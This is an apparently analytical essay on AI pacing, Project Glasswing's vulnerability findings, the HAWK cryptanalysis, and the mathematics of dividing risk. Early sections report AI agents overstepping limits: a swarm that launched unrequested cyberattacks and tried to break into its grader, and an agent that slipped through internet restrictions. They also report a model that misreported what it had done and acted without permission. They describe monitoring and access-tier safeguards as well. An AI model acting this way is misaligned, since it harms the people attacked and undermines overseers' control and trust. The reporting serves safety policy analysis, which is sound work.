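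METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and had little confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. This is a serious problem for a hazard cap, because assessors must be able to tell a risk of 1 per cent a month from one of 5 per cent. METR had better access than most outsiders, but still based its conclusion largely on what the models could not do, which assessors will be unable to rely on as models improve.

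OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra also gives some evidence on whether safety knowledge carries over from one model to the next. The model did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and the company cancelled its release in the autumn of 2026. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons: the model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes reaching for outside tools when that might be unsafe.

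The two models were less than a month apart, so methods that had worked on one evidently didn't guarantee the same behaviour in the next. But OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, and those tests are safety knowledge too. We can't tell from one cancelled model how much safety knowledge stops working from one generation to the next. Researchers could measure this by applying the same safety methods to a series of increasingly capable models.

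### What the companies did in 2026

The first large slowdown followed the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and that were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

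OpenAI explained its response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

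The episode produced one of the few published figures for a safety tax. OpenAI's new monitoring system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that this adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Stricter security also delayed research significantly, but OpenAI didn't say by how much. A company can accept a 20 per cent increase in computing much more easily than Gan's year without customers, but monitoring only helps to detect a model's dangerous behaviour as it happens and doesn't change the model's goals.

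OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. An agent had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which leaked users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. At the end of the month, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hoped these documents would eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries, but accepted that AI was not yet ready for that standard.

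By then Amodei had published his first essay, under growing pressure from staff across the industry. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Later in September, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere wrote a paper about the danger of AI that automates AI research, and asked the government to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk agreed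 with pacing but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's suggestion matches the older wording of Bostrom's principle, which was about delaying the implementation of a dangerous technology, not its development. It would reduce misuse by customers but do less about the dangers that prompted the essay, because the swarm escaped during testing, before any customer had it.

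Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation built on risk assessments, testing with outside audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing in general. Anthropic had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first long stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November until January at the earliest. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company had moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, though that number doesn't measure how much the fixes reduced catastrophic risk.

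In Gan's model, a six-week pause with safety research at its normal share removes about 11 per cent of later hazard. If a company put all its computing power into safety for those six weeks, the pause would remove about 28 per cent. Anthropic kept serving customers and released new models, so even 11 per cent is probably too high. Such short delays could help with a particular weakness, such as poor protection against model theft, but they are far too short for the 57-fold reduction in Gan's scenario.

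Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into more capable successors, although safety research may continue. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project similarly proposed making companies do research with older models, but with a much longer lag of nine months.

That kind of rule gave unreliable results in Gan's simulations. Across ten versions of the safety technology, a lag long enough to use up the year of permitted delay did anything from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36, whereas pausing capability research and moving the computing power to safety always lowered it, by 21 to 68 points. Amodei's waiting period would also give people time to study each new model before it helps to build the next. Gan's equations don't include that benefit, so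 the comparison is a little unfair to Amodei.

OpenAI published its own proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), they would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence and require developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows. OpenAI wanted to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the ability a model gains by reasoning step by step. A company's models could therefore become considerably more dangerous without passing a perplexity threshold.

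### Can anyone check a delay?

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it will decide when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing. The post accepts that the delay was probably real, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. But it points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay and two more models came out ten days before the listing, so the delay applied to future products and not to the ones Anthropic was about to sell.

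Amodei's answer to this is embedded evaluators, who could at least confirm dates. thezvi, who supports the idea, thinks companies have not provided the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that compulsory risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to evade them. The 14-day rule would be especially hard to enforce because it exempts safety research. Work such as RLHF can make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety research.

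### Rivals, China and the regulator

A company that waits alone may lose its place. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, publicly supported the first essay, yet Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

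A company that delays on its own can still prevent an internal accident, such as the one that began the summer's incident. But, as Bostrom warned, the delay helps the world very little if less careful developers soon catch up. Amodei and Altman therefore want common standards, which would raise questions of competition law as well as trust.

Common standards in the United States would not bind other countries. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown after the first essay, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* took the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. Relations later improved enough for the White House to set up an incident hotline with China, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline doesn't slow AI development in either country.

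Amodei's position makes agreement harder. He wants cooperation with China on safety while the United States keeps its restrictions on chip exports. Those restrictions may lengthen the American lead, which would let Gan's government delay for longer, but they also give China a reason to see pacing as part of a plan to keep it behind. thezvi thinks the American lead is already large enough to make the danger from China a weaker objection than Amodei suggests. He would like Amodei to say plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would help show whether Amodei objects to pausing itself or only to losing the race, since someone with only the second objection should welcome a pause that applies to everyone.

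Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules and use them to keep newcomers out.

The second half of this objection seems weaker for waiting periods than for most regulation, because a rule about models that advance the frontier would not restrict a newcomer until it caught up. The first half is harder to dismiss, because Gan's government needs to know the hazard, choose the cap and enforce it on every company, so an error in its estimate affects the whole industry at once. If it overestimates how productive safety research is, every laboratory will resume development too early, relying on the same official assurance.

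## Has putting protection first worked where it was tried?

No government has slowed AI for anything close to the year that Gan's model requires, so evidence about the ordering strategy has to come mostly from other cases. In energy and refrigeration, the dangerous technology was already in use everywhere when governments began to promote a safer one, so policy could shorten the gap between the two but not prevent it.

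### Solar panels and refrigerants

Sandbrink and his co-authors chose low-emission energy as their leading example, and solar power has some of the clearest figures. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from a new large solar plant cost about 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour on average in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) attributed roughly 60 per cent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012 to government policies that enlarged the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, because higher sales paid for private research and bigger factories.

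Cheap solar panels have not yet displaced fossil fuels. In 2024 solar supplied about 7 per cent of the world's electricity and coal about 34 per cent, according to the research group Ember, and carbon dioxide emissions from energy reached a record that year. Governments did much more to speed up solar than to hold back fossil fuels, so a lot of the new solar power met extra demand instead of replacing fossil fuels.

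Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when strict regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as a treaty came closer. Governments agreed on the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, in 1987. By the UN Environment Programme's count, countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the substances the treaty controls. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the treaty, ozone over most of the world should return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

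Policy probably accounts for almost all of this. Refrigerators cooled by CFCs worked well, so their owners had little reason to pay for a substitute, and DuPont's stop-start research suggests that the company wanted one only when it expected a law. The treaty also survived some cheating, as Bostrom had argued it could. Scientists detected new emissions of one banned CFC after 2012 and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions fell again after they published the finding. But many manufacturers switched to HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments had to agree to cut those too.

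### Giving defenders the tool first

Computer security is harder, because the same skill finds a flaw for an attacker and for the programmer who wants to repair it. An AI developer can't build the defensive half of that skill first, but it can choose who gets the whole of it first. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, call this differential access, a term they introduced in a 2025 report. They want to make the gap between what defenders and attackers can do as wide as possible. Their scheme has three levels, which become stricter as a capability becomes more dangerous:

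- **Promote access.** The developer releases the capability widely and actively helps defenders to use it.
- **Manage access.** The developer admits people according to who they are and what they intend to do.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few vetted defenders can use the capability.

Defenders have priority even at the strictest level, so that they can prepare for the day when attackers have something similar.

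On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and at first declined to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found flaws including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

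Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to repair their own products and open-source software, which anyone may inspect and use. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

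OpenAI preferred to admit many more people. It had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, and a week after the Glasswing announcement it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anyone who passed OpenAI's identity checks could get fewer refusals, and people who proved more about themselves could get more permissive models.

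OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the access levels with two requests. The first is for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, but the version for verified defenders writes it. The second is to run the attack against a live website. The defenders' version refuses this too, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialists who test systems with the owner's permission, runs the attack. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so the company did not expect it to be much more capable than the ordinary model.

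The two companies' approaches have since become more alike. On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate AI systems detect requests about cyberattacks and pass them to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards, remained limited to selected defenders. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded three-tier programme to which security professionals can apply. OpenAI became stricter as its models became more dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first.

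For about two months, only defenders chosen by Anthropic could use a model of this class. After that, a public version was available, but attackers still had to get past its safeguards. Participants in an outside contest found no general way to evade them in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test.

### What the head start achieved

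Firefox is the clearest success. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks earlier in 2026. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had since found and fixed 271 in a single version while testing Mythos Preview. By then, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

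Anthropic didn't publish how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired. Outsiders can't easily count the repairs, because a company can fix its own product without telling anyone what was wrong.

The results are easier to follow for open-source software. Anthropic scans it with Mythos Preview and other Claude models and publishes running totals on a dashboard. The May figures below come from Anthropic's first update and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

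| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

By November, outside security firms had examined 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. This is strong evidence that the models find real bugs, but the firms had examined only about 17 per cent of the total, and Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious. The confirmed flaws also include bugs that somebody had already reported and others that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

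A real bug may also be less serious than the model rates it. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved either rating. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later received a series of 34 reports. They found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

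VulnCheck, a security company, judged the whole project much more harshly. It counted 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, about 0.6 per cent, and called the result a "staggering failure".

Both numbers are on Anthropic's site, but dividing 217 by 37,966 doesn't give a fair fix rate. The 37,966 are candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anybody has checked it. Maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's larger total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The fairer rate is therefore 629 out of 5,087, or about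 12 per cent.

Neither total includes repairs that partners made to their own products, such as Mozilla's 271. The figure of 217 also seems too low, since VulnCheck itself found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Cornelißen points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its article by advertising its products, which may explain the article's tone.

In September, VulnCheck identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. VulnCheck also took the rise in the ledger's duplicates, from two in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign of this. But the rise doesn't support that reading, because Anthropic uses "duplicate" for two of its own findings that turn out to be the same bug.

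Much of this still depends on trusting Anthropic. After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details. The ledger partly addresses that complaint. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details, and later publishes the details themselves, so anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The hash can't show whether another model would have found the same bug.

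### Finding became faster than fixing

Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models found about 91 possible flaws a day. Anthropic and its reviewers reported about 21 a day, and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled. At three a day, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported. Some of those reports are wrong or unimportant, so the real backlog is smaller, but it was still growing in November.

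AI sped up finding software flaws, the first stage of a long process. After a model finds a possible flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many maintainers have little help. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a report on 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers.

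A patch protects only the people who install it. When OpenAI and a group of researchers discovered a severe flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, the NSA and FBI told users to patch their systems or take them offline, according to IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance*. The flaw had been there since 2014. Releasing a patch can also temporarily help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't updated.

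Repairs go faster when the people who find a flaw own the code. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen's small project verified 120 flaws before reporting them to 15 open-source projects, and he says the maintainers have fixed 80 per cent. The figure is his own, from a much smaller effort, and he may have chosen responsive projects. Anthropic, by contrast, has skipped outside checks on many reports to get through its backlog. By November, it had sent maintainers 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

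Slow repairs also help the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, so when each side finds 50 out of 100 flaws, the attacker is left with 25 it can use. If the defender has repaired only 12 per cent of its 50, or six flaws, the attacker can still use about 47.

VulnCheck found that attackers had so far exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But the low figure could mean that the head start worked, since maintainers usually patch a flaw before anyone catalogues it. It also leaves out flaws that only attackers know about.

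The head start will run out before the repairs are finished. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models with downloadable weights, which anyone can run without the developer's safeguards, are about eight months behind the best models. Counting from April, downloadable models would match Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

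Project Glasswing put protection first for companies that could fix their own code quickly. For much open-source software, it gave defenders an early list of problems but too little help fixing them.

### HAWK and the dispute over cryptography

Finding a flaw before anyone depends on the product avoids the repair problem. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which may eventually be able to forge today's signatures. Experts had already reviewed it for two years.

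Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

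Two of the slow stages in Project Glasswing, verification and installation, hardly arose for the HAWK result. Nobody had to install a patch, because no working system used HAWK. The result was also easy to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key.

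Green thinks the timing is fortunate. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), he notes that the world is just now replacing its old algorithms with ones designed to resist quantum computers, so AI can test the replacements before everybody relies on them. He mainly worries that AI might break all the mathematical problems the new algorithms depend on.

But the same kind of research could break encryption that banks and governments use now. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. VandeHei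 could not establish whether all three companies paused.

According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it. This is close to denying access by default, but for research instead of a finished model. The companies announced no pause in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December. They had restricted access to their findings, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

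In December 2026, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing down (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*). She favoured careful disclosure but argued that nobody can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

The case for a pause is stronger for encryption than for signatures. A spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once somebody breaks the encryption, and no later upgrade will protect those copies. Each year of delay gives organisations time to switch and makes old secrets less important. But a pause on all AI cryptography research would also stop the kind of test that removed HAWK, and governments might then adopt a weak replacement. It would make more sense to restrict research on attacks against algorithms in use and keep testing the candidates. The two can't always be separated, since a mathematical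 advance against a new scheme may also apply to schemes already in use.

### Selective access or protection for everyone?

The government's request relies on a small group to hold a dangerous capability safely. Buterin's defensive acceleration (d/acc) starts from distrust of that arrangement. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed building technologies that make defence easier and that people can use without depending on a central authority. His examples include air filters and ultraviolet lamps against airborne disease, software that programmers can prove secure, and systems that help the public judge whether online claims are true. He thought societies that are easy to defend tend to be freer, and gave mountainous Switzerland as an example.

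Buterin's update, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), accepted that putting protection first might not be enough if superintelligence arrives within a few years. He suggested making people who develop, deploy or use AI legally liable for the harm it causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI machines would need new authorisation every week from international bodies. The authorisation would work for all machines or none, so a government could not slow its rivals while exempting itself.

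The best argument for selective access is that repairs are slow. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April, attackers could have used a flaw as soon as they found it, while maintainers would still have had to write, test and distribute a patch. Selective access gives defenders a head start, which matters more when repairs take longer. It can also benefit people outside Project Glasswing, because a repair to OpenBSD or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

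The best argument for wide access is that a company can't put everyone who needs protection on its list. Ee and Kraprayoon worry about hospitals, water companies and ports, which often run old systems and can't compete with banks for security staff. They think such places have been fairly safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce, which AI may change. People on the list can also lose their access. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and later restored them. Defenders who control their own tools don't have that problem and avoid giving a few AI companies more power.

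Buterin's case is much stronger for air filters than for Mythos Preview. An air filter can't infect anybody, whereas a model that finds flaws helps whoever is using it. A short period of selective access to such a model seems justified, as long as defenders use the time to fix the flaws and distribute the fixes widely. Ee and Kraprayoon argue for roughly this combination. They compare access limits to the Covid lockdowns, which allowed time for vaccines. China kept the virus out for about two years, but too few of its elderly people were willing to take its less effective vaccines, and many died when the restrictions ended.

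Most of the early money in Project Glasswing went to finding flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in use of the model and only $4 million in donations that could help maintainers respond. In August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for much more of this work, including engineers to install the tools at places that can't afford their own. They cite UPGRADE, a US programme spending more than $40 million on finding and patching flaws in hospital systems. One of its teams is building digital copies of whole hospital networks so engineers can test patches before installing them on machines that patients depend on.

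## When does spreading a risk lower it, and when does it raise it?

Whether spreading a risk lowers it depends on how the separate outcomes combine. Only one person has to find a software flaw for everybody to get a patch, so having more people look makes it more likely that the flaw is found. But one unpatched computer may be enough to let an attacker into a hospital's network, and somebody is more likely to miss a computer when there are more of them to patch. Money is the easiest case, because gains and losses add up.

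### Dividing a cargo

In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated in 1954), Daniel Bernoulli describes a merchant called Sempronius who has goods worth 8,000 ducats abroad and can bring them home only by sea, where one ship in ten sinks. He will lose 800 ducats on average however he divides the cargo, because every part of it has the same one-in-ten chance of sinking. But his chance of losing the whole cargo is 10 per cent if he uses one ship, and only 1 per cent if he splits it between two that sink independently.

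Bernoulli assumed that an extra ducat matters less to people the more they already have. He calculated that Sempronius's cargo is worth 6,751 ducats to him on one ship and 7,033 split between two. The value keeps rising as he uses more ships, but never passes 7,200, the average amount that arrives. A merchant who cared equally about every ducat would value the cargo at 7,200 however many ships carried it, and would have no reason to divide it. Dividing is worthwhile only for people who think one very large loss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

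Most people who worry about human extinction think spreading a risk can make extinction less likely. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. If humanity lived in two isolated halves, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of being wiped out, the expected number of deaths would be the same, but the chance of extinction would fall to 0.01 per cent.

Dividing the cargo also makes some loss more likely. Sempronius has a 19 per cent chance of losing at least one ship if he uses two, and 65 per cent if he uses ten. He can accept that, because each of the ten carries only 800 ducats' worth of goods. But if the ten ships carried the parts of a machine that was useless unless complete, he would have only a 35 per cent chance of getting a working machine. He would do better to put the whole machine on one ship, which has a 90 per cent chance of arriving.

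People often confuse dividing a risk with adding new ones. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his colleagues a coin-toss bet to win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused a single bet but was willing to make 100 of them, believing that the law of averages would protect him. The series would have given him a more than 99 per cent chance of coming out ahead, but it would also have raised his largest possible loss from $100 to $10,000. Samuelson proved that someone who weighs outcomes by their probability, and who would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might lead to, cannot consistently accept the series. He thought his colleague should have asked to split the single bet into 100 smaller ones, each to win $2 or lose $1.

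Similarly, an insurance company that covers twice as many ships doubles the most it can lose. Each of the company's owners bears less risk when more owners share the risk of the same ships.

Five laboratories that each run a fifth of a set of dangerous experiments create about the same total risk as one laboratory that runs the whole set, if all are equally careful. If each of the five runs the whole set, the total risk is almost five times as high. Rivals who keep their results secret are likely to repeat one another's experiments, so a plan to divide the work can easily lead to more experiments in total.

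### One success or one failure

Suppose several teams are looking for a vaccine and the world needs only one that works. If *n* independent teams each have a chance *q* of succeeding, the earlier formula for risk over several years also works here, with teams in place of years:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each team has a 50 per cent chance, five teams have about a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one vaccine.

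Now suppose that several laboratories keep samples of a virus that would start a pandemic if it escaped. If each laboratory has an independent chance *p* of a leak, the calculation has the same form:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of five laboratories has an independent 5 per cent chance of a leak that causes a pandemic, the chance of at least one such leak is about 23 per cent. The same calculation gives the chance that at least one of several projects succeeds, but in that case people want the event to happen.

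| Number of independent projects | At least one success, at 50 per cent each | At least one disaster, at 5 per cent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% |

The benefit of adding vaccine teams shrinks quickly. A sixth team raises the chance of success by less than two percentage points, while a sixth laboratory with the virus raises the chance of a leak by almost four. When each laboratory's chance of a leak, *p*, is small, the total chance across *n* laboratories is roughly *n* × *p*, so doubling the number of laboratories barely changes the total if each one also halves its chance of a leak.

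### What the projects have in common

Both formulas assume that the projects are independent. If they are perfectly correlated, extra projects add neither benefit nor danger. Five vaccine teams that always succeed or fail together have a 50 per cent chance of success, the same as one team, and five laboratories that would all leak in the same circumstances have a 5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, the same as one laboratory.

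Most real projects are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that all five vaccine teams fail because they are targeting the wrong part of the virus. If the target is right, each team has a 62.5 per cent chance of success, so each still has a 50 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 97 to 79 per cent, and no number of similar teams can raise it above 80 per cent. A sixth team with the same target adds less than half a percentage point. A sixth team with a different target and an independent 50 per cent chance raises the total to about 90 per cent.

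A funder can discover this problem only by asking what the teams have in common, because each team's chance of success is 50 per cent in both versions of the example.

Investors have the same problem. Some earlier writers had assumed that anyone who held enough different shares could be almost certain of the average return. Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, rejected this because the returns are "too intercorrelated". His measure of risk was variance, the average squared distance of the return from its expected value. For *n* equally risky shares held in equal amounts, with the same correlation *r* between every pair, the portfolio's variance as a fraction of one share's variance is:

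*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*

If the correlation is 0.3, ten shares reduce the variance to 37 per cent of the original, and a hundred reduce it to about 31 per cent. Adding more shares can't reduce it below 30 per cent.

Correlation makes leaks from the virus laboratories happen at the same time, without changing the expected number of leaks. This helps if the first leak already does all the harm, since five laboratories that always leak together are no more likely to start a pandemic than one. If each leak does separate damage, the average harm stays the same and the worst case becomes more likely. Common safety procedures are a good idea if they make each laboratory less likely to leak, but making the laboratories leak together is no substitute for that.

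The same mathematics applies to defence in depth, where one working safeguard is enough. Dung and Mai calculate in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) that ten AI safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. But a 1 per cent chance of a weakness common to all ten would raise the risk to about 1 per cent.

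### Best shot and weakest link

The formulas also hold *q* and *p* fixed, although people may work less hard if they know others are working on the same problem. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied how this affects public goods, which everyone can use without leaving less for others. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer added "best shot" goods, where only the largest contribution counts, and "weakest link" goods, where only the smallest does.

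Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the cases with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined work. In the weakest-link case, attackers can climb over the lowest section, so the wall protects the city only as well as that section does. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

In Varian's model of the best-shot case, only the person with the most to gain relative to the cost does any work, and everybody else relies on that person. Such reliance can undo much of the benefit of having many projects. Suppose each of five vaccine teams works less hard because it expects one of the others to succeed. If each team's chance of success falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 97 to 67 per cent. If each team's chance falls below about 13 per cent, the five together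 are less likely to succeed than a single team that felt fully responsible and kept its 50 per cent chance.

People have less reason to rely on others in the weakest-link case, because nobody else's work can make up for a low section of wall. But nobody has a reason to build higher than the lowest section. The builders can therefore settle at any common height from zero up to the height that the least concerned builder would choose. If one builder goes first where the others can see, they will settle at the top of that range.

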